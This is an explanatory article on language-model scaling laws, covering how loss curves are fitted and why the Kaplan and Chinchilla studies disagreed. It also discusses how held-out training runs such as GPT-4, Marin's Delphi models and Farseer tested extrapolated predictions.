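# Extrapolating AI Scaling Laws and Justifying Belief in Continued Scaling

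## What a scaling law says and what belief in continued scaling claims

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, the amount of training data, or the amount of computation used to train it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, fit these curves to small training runs and use them to predict how well a large run will do. They do this because they can usually train the largest models only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, so they can't try several versions at full size and keep the best. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of the field by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), describes researchers extrapolating from smaller runs to choose a model's design and its hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate).

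These curves have given rise to a broader expectation that larger models will keep being better, often put as "scaling will continue". The curves support some versions of that expectation much better than others.

### Prediction, loss and compute

The first stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

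*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to "chocolate". The penalty is 0.69 if that probability is one half, 2.30 if it is one in ten, and 4.61 if it is one in a hundred. A model's loss is its average penalty over a large body of text it has not seen, and lower is better. Some developers publish this loss as log-perplexity.

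A loss figure depends on the test text and on how the software cuts that text into tokens, so two models' losses are comparable only when both match. It also covers only pretraining, which developers follow with other stages such as reinforcement learning, in which they reward the model for good answers or completed tasks. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on figures that OpenAI released in November 2026, therefore estimates that the measure misses at least half the picture.

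Three quantities stand on the other side of a scaling law. The parameters, N, are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The tokens, D, are the pieces of text that it trains on. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and a simple approximation ties it to the other two:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The factor of six comes from counting operations, as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) did in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To make one prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations per token. Working backwards from the error to determine how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

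### The formula and its exponents

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss followed a power law in each of these quantities, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. In their fit, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95.

That cannot go on for ever, and they noted as much. Language is partly unpredictable. After "I really like" a sentence can continue in many sensible ways, and even a perfect predictor would often put less than full probability on the word that the writer chose. Hoffmann and colleagues built this floor into the formula that is now standard:

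$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

E is the irreducible loss, the level that the formula approaches as the model and its training data grow without limit. A/Nᵃ is the penalty for having a finite model, and it shrinks as parameters are added. B/Dᵇ is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The two penalties make up the reducible loss, the part that scaling can remove. A and B set how large the penalties are to begin with, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink. All five constants are estimated by fitting the formula, including E, which nobody can observe directly because nobody can train an infinite model.

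With a fixed budget of compute, a developer has to trade the two penalties against each other, because a larger model leaves operations for fewer tokens. The formula puts the lowest loss at the point where aA/Nᵃ equals bB/Dᵇ. Substituting D = C/6N into that condition gives the best model size, which grows as C to the power b/(a+b), and the best amount of data, which grows as C to the power a/(a+b). Both penalties then fall at the same rate, and the formula reduces to a curve in compute alone:

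$$L(C) = E + K\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{ab}{a+b}$$

Here K is another constant. If a and b were both 0.3, γ would be 0.15, and the developer should use a hundredfold increase in compute to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the tokens.

An exponent of 0.15 is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10 to the power −0.15, or 0.71, which removes about 30% of it. The next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left. The table below shows this for an invented model with an irreducible loss of 1.70 and a reducible loss of 1.00.

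| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10× | 0.71 | 2.41 |
| 100× | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 1,000× | 0.35 | 2.05 |
| 10,000× | 0.25 | 1.95 |

Halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times the compute, and halving it again takes another hundredfold increase. If the exponent were 0.30, each halving would take only a tenfold increase. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, so smaller gains from each additional unit of compute do not by themselves show a departure from it. A departure would be a trend break, where the measured slope itself changes.

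The floor also affects prediction. In the table, the first tenfold step lowers the total loss by 11%. A curve with no floor and an exponent of 0.05, the compute exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to the whole loss, would give the same drop. By the third step, the curve with a floor falls by less than 7%, while the other still falls by 11%. Two formulas can therefore match across the observed range (the span of sizes, data and compute in the runs used for the fit) but give different predictions when they are extrapolated, meaning used beyond that range.

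### Four claims inside "scaling will continue"

Someone who expects scaling to continue may mean any of four things:

1. Loss will keep following the fitted curve.
2. Lower loss will bring greater general capability.
3. Particular abilities will arrive at particular scales.
4. Developers will be able to obtain the compute and data, at a price worth paying.

The claim about loss is the narrowest. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) calls it the weak scaling hypothesis, and a training run can clearly contradict it. The cleanest test is a held-out run, which researchers leave out of the fit and then compare with the curve's prediction. This test needs compute figures as well as losses. OpenAI's 2026 chart plots the log-perplexity of its models by date, and Raschka says he would still love to see it plotted against training operations. Without the compute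 figures, a reader cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of better data or methods.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, holds in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues that better text prediction leads to broader capability because a model learns the easy regularities first, such as letter frequencies and spelling, and fixing the remaining errors takes some grasp of the world. For example, any reader knows whether "he" or "she" should come later in a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream, but Gwern estimates that a model that always gets such pronouns right gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. A tiny reduction in loss could therefore reflect a large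 gain in understanding.

The example also shows how little we can learn from the average, since a fall of 0.02 bits might come from better handling of pronouns or from memorising more names and boilerplate. Gwern likewise worries that a model could keep absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether continued improvement in loss would carry over to useful language tasks. Raschka finds that log-perplexity still tracks perceived real-world performance remarkably well, though he calls it a measure of prediction, not of success at tasks.

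Forecasting a particular ability is harder still. Kaplan and colleagues compared the smooth fall in loss to economic growth, which can be steady without showing which technologies are behind it. Researchers call an ability emergent when it is absent in smaller models, appears in larger ones, and was not predicted from the smaller ones. Gwern asked whether anyone had quantitatively predicted the scale at which the new abilities of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, would appear, and knew of nobody who had. When OpenAI published its chart six years later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi, made the same complaint about every model on it.

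As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe it, the strong scaling hypothesis is that new abilities keep appearing as loss falls. This is less specific than a forecast about a particular ability. It leaves open which abilities will appear and when, so it could be true even if every dated forecast failed. It is therefore little help to a developer who needs to know whether the next model will be able to break into a computer network.

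A fitted loss curve does not predict whether anyone will pay for the next step. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million. At constant prices and with the illustrative exponent of 0.15, each halving of the reducible loss multiplies the cost by about 100, so the first halving from there would cost $500 million and the second $50 billion. Cheaper hardware and better methods reduce these sums. Training data must grow too. If data and model size grow in equal proportion, a hundred times Chinchilla's compute calls for 14 trillion tokens, and ten thousand times calls for 140 trillion. Developers also do not always aim for the lowest loss. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they deliberately train some small models on far more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run.

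*When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) retells a parable about aircraft. Passenger planes had grown faster and larger for years before Boeing developed the 747 in the 1960s, and some people expected the trend to continue until commercial space travel. Airliners today fly at about the speed of the 747. Concorde showed that faster ones were physically possible, but few airlines found them worth the money.

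Evidence for one of the four claims is not evidence for the next. Loss could stay on its curve for another factor of a thousand while the gains went into things nobody needs, or while nobody paid for the run. Likewise, a lack of progress in released products doesn't show that the loss curve has bent. In December 2024 the software developer Willison (2024) summarised an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl on whether model scaling had stopped working. The reason for suspecting that it had was that no large laboratory had produced a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. That is equally consistent with a loss curve that had bent and with one that held while developers put their effort elsewhere. On Zvi's reading of OpenAI's later figures, pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and most of the progress in those years came from the later stages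 of training, which favours the second explanation for that company.

### Belief without evidence and belief before direct evidence

People who doubt that scaling will continue sometimes call the expectation faith, and some of its supporters have invited that description. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the field had the ideas all along and that the missing piece, besides data and compute, was "conviction". In *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Wolfe quotes him as saying that "success is guaranteed" with a large dataset and a very big network.

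Such words can express two quite different states of mind. One is belief without evidence, as when someone who has seen no results from models of any size is sure that a model a thousand times larger would be better. Gwern recalls that the case for scaling looked much like this in 2004 and "smacked of numerology", because no general learning algorithm existed that improved when simply given more computing power.

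The other is belief based on smaller models, before there is any evidence from the larger one. Before they trained Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues had the losses of more than 400 models, the largest with just over 16 billion parameters. They had no result from a 70-billion-parameter model trained their way, so they had to infer how it would perform from the smaller models. The AI researcher Sam Bowman, quoted in Willison (2023), says such inferences are commercially valuable because they let research teams propose training projects costing many millions of dollars with "reasonable confidence" that the results will be worth having.

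This is the usual case, because whoever pays for a large run has to decide before it starts, and direct evidence arrives only after the money is spent. The indirect evidence supports some claims better than others. For loss, researchers have measured the quantity they want to predict, but they don't know how far past the observed range the curve holds. For an ability that no smaller model shows, there may be no trend to extend, and anyone predicting it has to rely on the loss curve and an assumed link between loss and that ability. If the link is weak enough, the belief is hard to distinguish from one held without any evidence. The main question is therefore how much confidence results from smaller models can justify in each of the four claims.

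## Controlled training runs and how a curve is fitted to them

Smaller training runs can justify confidence in a larger one only if the curve fitted to them is right. Fitting that curve is harder than it looks. The two best-known studies, from 2020 and 2022, gave developers conflicting advice about how to allocate their compute, and it took until 2024 for researchers to trace most of the discrepancy to the smallest models.

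### From a set of runs to a curve

Estimating a scaling law starts with choosing a range of model sizes and token counts. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used a higher range, with most of their models above 500 million parameters and up to 500 billion tokens. The range has to be wide because doubling a model's size lowers the loss by only a few percent, and small errors can obscure the trend across a narrow range.

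The researcher then chooses hyperparameters for each model size, including the learning rate and batch size. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Most recipes raise it from near zero during warm-up and lower it later during decay. The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes between updates. A scaling law should describe the best loss each size can reach, so a badly tuned model adds a point that is too high, and the researcher can't detect this from the point alone.

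Training yields a loss for each combination of model size and data, and the researcher picks a formula to run through them. Kaplan and colleagues used one with no floor:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

Here N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are fitted constants, and the exponents α_N and α_D are about 0.076 and 0.095. The outer power applies to the whole sum, so the benefit of extra data depends on model size. In the standard formula, the penalties for limited size and limited data are independent.

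A close fit is not enough to choose between formulas. *Skaling* (2026) compares the standard formula with a hybrid formula on the same collection of runs, and both account for more than 99% of the variation in loss. But the standard formula's error is about three times the hybrid's for models larger than those in the fit, and more than twice the hybrid's for larger amounts of data.

A computer fits the curve by searching for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of predicted and measured loss, so that a 1% miss counted the same everywhere. They scored the misses with the Huber loss, which squares small misses but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs could not dominate. Because such a search can get stuck on a poor answer, they started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of constants.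 When they raised the cut-off between small and large misses, the curve followed the smallest runs too closely and badly predicted larger runs left out of the fit.

The last step is to plot the residuals, the differences between the measured results and the formula's predictions. If the formula suits the data, they scatter around zero at every scale. Several in a row on the same side of zero suggest a wrong formula, a poor search for its parameters, or badly trained models. Hoffmann and colleagues' residuals were largest for their smallest runs, those below about 10²¹ operations.

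### Three ways to find the best model size

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. They assumed that the best size grows as compute raised to some power, which the rest of this section calls the size exponent. The matching exponent for data is one minus the size exponent. They estimated the size exponent in three ways.

One method was to fix the model sizes and vary the amount of training data. The researchers trained models with 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. As a run proceeds, its compute adds up and its loss falls. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the model with the lowest loss. They then fitted a power law relating the size of these models to compute, and its exponent was 0.50.

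Hoffmann and colleagues also trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. Larger models got fewer tokens, so that the total compute stayed the same. At each budget, the loss falls and then rises as size increases, because the smallest models can't make full use of the text and the largest see too little of it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its minimum as the best size. They found that the best size grows as compute to the power 0.49. This method doesn't need a formula for how loss depends on model size and data, so it is a useful check on methods that do.

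The direct approach fitted the standard loss formula to all the final losses at once and calculated the best model size from its constants. The size exponent, b/(a+b), was 0.46. A direct fit uses every run and also estimates the irreducible loss, but its accuracy depends on how well the formula describes the losses and how well the search finds the best-fitting constants.

### Opposite advice from two studies

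Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had estimated the exponent for model size at 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for data. With those exponents, a developer with a thousand times the compute should train a model about 155 times larger on only 6.5 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data," and developers built their models accordingly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

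With an exponent of 0.50, the same thousandfold increase requires about 32 times the parameters and 32 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that Gopher should have been about a quarter of its size and trained on four times the data. At 10²¹ operations, the 2020 rule gives 4.68 billion parameters and theirs gives 2.86 billion. To compare the rules, they trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. They also tested their rule at nearly 600 times that budget by training Chinchilla.

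Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule for the misleading result of the 2020 study's careful experiments, but later experiments showed that it explained little of the gap. Their suspicion was reasonable. The 2020 study used one schedule for every run, with the decay spread over about 130 billion tokens. A model measured long before the end of that schedule has a higher loss than one whose learning rate has already come down, so short runs looked worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length.

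Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause, and they found it mostly with algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had left the embedding out of their parameter counts. The embedding is the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and leaving it out had given them cleaner curves. In a large model it hardly matters, but in a small one it can be most of the model. Pearce and Song fitted this relation to the designs of the Chinchilla models:

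$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}$$

where N is the count without the embedding. A model with N of 1 million has about 5.7 million parameters in all, and one with N of 10 million has about 20 million. The first count rises tenfold between them, while the full count rises only three and a half times. At a billion parameters the two counts differ by about 5%. Across small models, then, the best size appears to grow with compute faster than it really does.

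Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models over the range of sizes in the 2020 study, and counted parameters as that study did. The size exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which published set of constants they used. They also trained five tiny models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent for these was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embedding parameters, so the same experiments could support either the Chinchilla result or the 2020 one.

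In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) re-created the 2020 procedure with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected it one step at a time. Their experiments used two datasets and more than 900 runs.

| Procedure | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Size exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 procedure re-created | 0.864 | 0.835 |
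| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune settings for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every possible token. Omitting it understated the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up lasted about 1.57 billion tokens at every model size. For small models, the best stopping point fell during the warm-up or just after it, so they had to train on extra text to get through it. In the final step, Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one setting of the optimiser (the routine that updates the parameters) separately for each model size. Learning-rate decay, the originally suspected cause, changed the exponent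 by only 0.03.

Their starting point is above 0.73 because the raw measurements in the 2020 study gave 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues then adjusted mathematically for batch size, which removed part of the error and brought the figure down to 0.73. The parameter count could therefore account for nearly all of the gap that Pearce and Song studied but only part of the larger gap.

In the re-created 2020 procedure, a power law accounted for 99.8% and 99.9% of the variation in the best model size on the two datasets. A power law fit the corrected procedure's results no better. The re-created procedure gave a nearly perfect straight line with the wrong slope, because each error was greatest in the smallest models and shrank gradually with size, which tilted the line without visibly bending it.

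Porian and colleagues also found that the original and fully corrected procedures gave almost the same curve of loss against compute. Poor tuning had raised the small models' losses, leaving out the last layer had understated their compute, and the two errors happened to cancel. A fit can therefore predict the loss roughly correctly and still give the wrong model size.

### Recovering the Chinchilla data from a picture

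Two of the methods in the 2022 study supported training on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Chinchilla used, but the constants from the direct fit implied about 70. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) set out to repeat the direct fit using a figure in the 2022 paper.

The figure shows each run as a dot, placed by model size and training compute and coloured by loss. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI converted it to a format that stores the position and colour of every dot as text. They used the axis labels to work out each run's model size and compute, and the colour scale to work out its loss. The scale had only 256 colours, so they could recover each loss only to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. They then set aside five with unusually high losses, all from models trained on less than half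 a token per parameter, and fitted the standard formula to the other 240.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E, irreducible loss | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A, scale of the size penalty | 406 | 482 (125) |
| a, exponent for parameters | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B, scale of the data penalty | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| b, exponent for tokens | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
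| Size exponent, b/(a+b) | 0.454 | 0.513 (0.02) |

The changes in E and b were statistically significant, while those in A, B and a were not. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods and with the Chinchilla model itself. This agreement strengthens the main conclusion that model size and data should grow together.

The two sets of constants predict almost the same loss in the middle of the data. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the old constants give a loss of 2.531 and the new ones 2.530. But the old fit attributes 1.69 of that loss to the floor and 0.48 to limited data, while the new fit attributes 1.82 and 0.36. Runs in this region measure the total loss well but measure its parts poorly, and those parts determine how the loss changes as models grow.

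Part of the poor fit came from rounding. The paper printed b as 0.28, though a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. Because the formula raises the number of tokens to that power, the rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest came from the search for the best constants, in which Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the misses over all the runs instead of adding them up. The average was so small that the search program stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed.

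The same fault explains why the original study reported an implausibly narrow interval. Hoffmann and colleagues had put the size exponent from the direct fit between 0.454 and 0.455. They estimated this interval by refitting the formula to 100 random samples of their runs and measuring how much the answers varied. Because each search stopped close to where it had started, the answers hardly varied. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the original would take about 2,500 times as many runs, or roughly 600,000, and the 2022 study had fewer than 500.

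### Why small models are harder to tune

By 2025 many researchers had concluded that very small models were useless for fitting scaling laws. Li and colleagues varied the choices involved in fitting and found the process fragile. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that scaling laws do hold for tiny models, and that researchers miss them because they don't search hard enough for good hyperparameters.

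They fitted the standard formula to models of about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to check their choices, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each size they drew random configurations of seven settings, including the batch size, the length of the warm-up and a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1. They tried more than 800 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two and 64 at the largest. Each run used about 32 tokens per parameter, and they recorded the loss at eight points during the run. They then fitted the curve to the best loss for each combination of model size and amount of data, leaving out the two shortest training lengths, which fitted badly.

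To see how much the search mattered, they repeated the fit with fewer configurations and tested each fit against the best results of the full search. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, bad settings still added too much noise for a reliable estimate. With 64, the law was clear but predicted the larger models poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256. In their best fit from the full search, the typical error at 268 million parameters, eight times the size of any model in the fit, was about 0.0045 bits per character.

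Other choices mattered less or in different ways. Decaying the learning rate cut the squared error in the final test by 98%, although it had barely affected the size exponent in the 2024 experiments. Six ways of counting parameters all gave usable laws, although the count had badly distorted the size exponent in 2020. These results are compatible because a mistake can ruin a loss prediction but barely change how a budget is divided, or the reverse.

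Small models are harder to tune because a smaller share of their possible settings works well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random configurations therefore have about a 28% chance of including one that good at the smaller size and about a 73% chance at the larger. Being within 0.1 bits is a loose standard, since that is more than 20 times the final law's typical error.

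Lourie and colleagues also estimated how many independent combinations of settings affect the loss near its best value. They call this the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, and it fell to about one as models grew. Leaving random noise aside, the gap between the best run found and the best run possible shrinks with the number of runs M as

$$\text{gap} \propto M^{-2/\gamma}$$

Quadrupling the number of runs only halves the gap if γ is 4, but cuts it to a sixteenth if γ is 1. The researchers could measure this change but not fully explain it, and none of their simple models of how the best settings shift with size captured the details.

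Poor tuning can hide a scaling law or distort it. If the extra loss it causes varies erratically from size to size, the points scatter and no curve fits them. If the extra loss shrinks steadily as models grow, the points still form a smooth curve, but it is too steep. The 2024 experiments showed this second pattern, in which a long warm-up and untuned settings each added as much as 0.5 to the loss at small budgets and very little at large ones.

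The smallest models also have a surprisingly strong influence on the prediction. Suppose that the floor is known, so that the reducible loss follows a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In a standard straight-line fit to K sizes, Lourie and colleagues show, an error at size j carries over to the prediction with the weight

$$h_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(u_\star - \bar u)(u_j - \bar u)}{\sum_k (u_k - \bar u)^2}$$

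where u_j is the logarithm of that size, ū is the average over all the sizes and u⋆ is the logarithm of the size to predict. For four sizes that double each time, and a target three doublings past the last, the weights from smallest to largest are −1.10, −0.20, 0.70 and 1.60. If bad tuning raises the reducible loss of the smallest model by 5%, the prediction for the target comes out a little more than 5% too low. A developer who skimps on tuning the smallest models will therefore expect too much from the largest.

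A thorough search on small models takes relatively little compute. When data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

### One recipe within one range

A careful set of runs establishes a regularity for one recipe (one model design, dataset and training method) within one range of model sizes and amounts of data. The regularity is more than an artefact of one laboratory's methods. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiment on another collection of web text and on computer code, and found size exponents of 0.50 and 0.53. Porian and colleagues found an exponent close to 0.50 with different software, different data and much smaller models.

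The exact constants do not carry over so easily. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a size exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's models were trained on some of it more than once. Li and colleagues surveyed more than 50 studies and found that many did not report the details needed to settle such a disagreement.

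The irreducible loss, or floor, is harder still to estimate. Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula several times, each time to a different sample of runs at the same four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimates of the floor varied widely. This affected a comparison between two places to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a model at a stable scale. When each design was fitted with its own floor, the older one appeared to overtake the newer one at sizes beyond any they had tested, but when both shared a floor, the newer one stayed ahead. They favoured the newer design because it was easier to tune and did better in the range where they had data.

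The original studies also found signs that their curves might not hold at larger scales. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that two of their own curves would contradict each other at around 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one had to fail by then. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their results, with somewhat different lines fitting the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their data. They warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size for very large budgets. They could not settle this with small runs, and at large scale they had only two comparable models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with no runs at intermediate scales.

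## Larger runs used to test the prediction

Only a larger training run can show whether a fitted curve still holds at larger scales, and how strong that evidence is depends on when the researchers fixed their prediction. Researchers fitting a curve to finished runs choose a formula, a way of counting parameters and which runs to leave out, and they can keep changing these choices until the curve fits. Held-out runs are a better test, but researchers who already know the results can still revise their choices after a miss. Fixing the prediction before the larger run prevents this, and publishing it in advance also prevents them from quietly dropping it.

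*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also shows that uncertainty about the exponent widens the range of possible results with the logarithm of the distance from the fitted runs. The resulting error can look small as a percentage of the total loss. In the earlier invented model, the floor is 1.70 and the fitted exponent is 0.15. If the true exponent is 0.14, the predicted loss at 10,000 times the compute is only 1.2% too low, but the developer would need almost twice the planned compute to reach it.

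### GPT-4's final loss

The best-known test is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law with a floor to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results. It reports that the curve predicted the final loss "with high accuracy".

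OpenAI's chart covers about ten orders of magnitude of compute, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). The small runs therefore covered about six, and the prediction extrapolated over another four.

But OpenAI gave no error figure or fitted constants. It also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot convert it into operations or repeat the fit. OpenAI also did not say whether it had made similar predictions for earlier models that turned out to be wrong. The result is good evidence that a developer with tight control over its training can predict the loss of much larger runs, but outsiders cannot check how accurate the prediction was.

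### Predictions with published errors

*Predict before you train* (Uslu, Nachman and Ré, 2026), a study in particle physics, reports the numbers that OpenAI left out. Its models take the particles in a jet, a spray of particles produced by a collision, as input and sort the jet into one of 210 classes, mostly according to the process that produced it. The loss depends on the probability that the model assigns to the correct class.

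Researchers fitted the standard formula to 136 combinations of model size and compute, the largest using 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. They then trained five larger models, using up to 3.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The formula's predictions for these five models were off by 0.02% to 0.66%, and by 0.26% on average. The error for the largest model was 0.22%.

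These runs were a meaningful test of the formula because the loss still had room to fall. The formula implies a loss of about 0.83 for the best run at the largest fitted budget, while the largest new model reached 0.7583. A forecast of no further improvement would therefore have been about 10% too high. The formula predicted the loss itself more accurately than its rate of decline. Between the smallest and largest of the five models, the predicted loss fell by 0.024 and the measured loss by 0.028. The largest model also used about a third more compute than the formula predicts is necessary to reach its loss.

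The five test models each processed three billion jets, three times as many as any run in the fit, and went through the collection about 2.8 times, so their reported loss is partly on examples they had already seen. The batch size also rose from 512 jets to 16,384. The prediction still held, but Uslu and colleagues could only narrow the irreducible loss to between 0 and about 0.2. The five runs also did not test the formula's recommended model size, which is at most about 100,000 parameters for the full collection, because the smallest of the five models had 16 million.

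For language models, the clearest test comes from Marin, an open project that announces some of its predictions in advance. Its Delphi models were all trained with one recipe, using from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that the team registered a forecast of the final loss for the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. That model used 300 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, so the largest fitted run used about 3 × 10²⁰ operations.

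Marin did the same for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The model had 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion were active at a time, and also took 10²³ operations. The team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before the launch, and the run achieved a lower one (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The lower loss is good for the model, but the difference is still a forecasting error, and its size matters as much as if the loss had been higher than predicted.

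### Farseer and the Chinchilla formula

A successful prediction can also help to choose between formulas that fit small runs about equally well. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 language models, using roughly three million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). They proposed a formula that they call Farseer:

$$L(N,D) = U(N) + B(N)\,D^{-A(N)}$$

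U, B and A are functions of model size with three fitted constants each, so the formula has nine constants. Unlike the standard formula, which researchers often call the Chinchilla form, Farseer lets the benefit of extra data vary with model size.

The researchers fitted it by comparing the losses of models of the same size trained on different amounts of text. Subtracting one loss from the other removes U, which depends only on size, and leaves the effect of the data. They estimated A and B separately for each size, fitted smooth curves to those estimates, and then fitted U to what remained.

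Li, Zheng and colleagues used 21 model sizes for their main fit, from 0.2 to 6.4 billion parameters excluding embeddings. The largest run used about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. They then predicted results for six models outside the fitted grid, with an average error of 0.50% for Farseer and 2.68% for the Chinchilla form. Farseer's error was therefore about 81% lower. They describe this as a 433% reduction, but an error can't fall by more than 100%.

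The largest target had 25.1 billion parameters, and Farseer's prediction of its loss was off by 0.47%. Li, Zheng and colleagues call this more than an order of magnitude beyond the fit, but the model is only about four times as large as the largest one used in the fit. The gap in compute is wider, at about 20 times the largest run in the fit if the model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla was.

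Farseer's predictions were much more accurate when the target model was closer in size to the models used for the fit. When the law was fitted to models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, its error in predicting a 6.4-billion-parameter model was 0.60%. When the fit included models of up to 5.4 billion, the error for the same target was 0.06%. The Farseer paper argues that the law should hold for still larger models because its errors show no upward trend with size, but the error at 25.1 billion parameters was about eight times the 0.06% figure.

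Li, Zheng and colleagues also used the 25.1-billion-parameter model, the largest test, to compare fitting methods and ways of counting parameters. They found that leaving out the embedding parameters cut the error by more than three quarters. If these comparisons influenced their final choices, the model was not a fully independent test.

Farseer cannot be right at every scale. With the published constants, its predicted loss approaches 0.002 bits per character as models grow without limit, which would mean that text is almost perfectly predictable. A formula can therefore accurately predict the loss of the next larger model and still be wrong about the limit that loss approaches.

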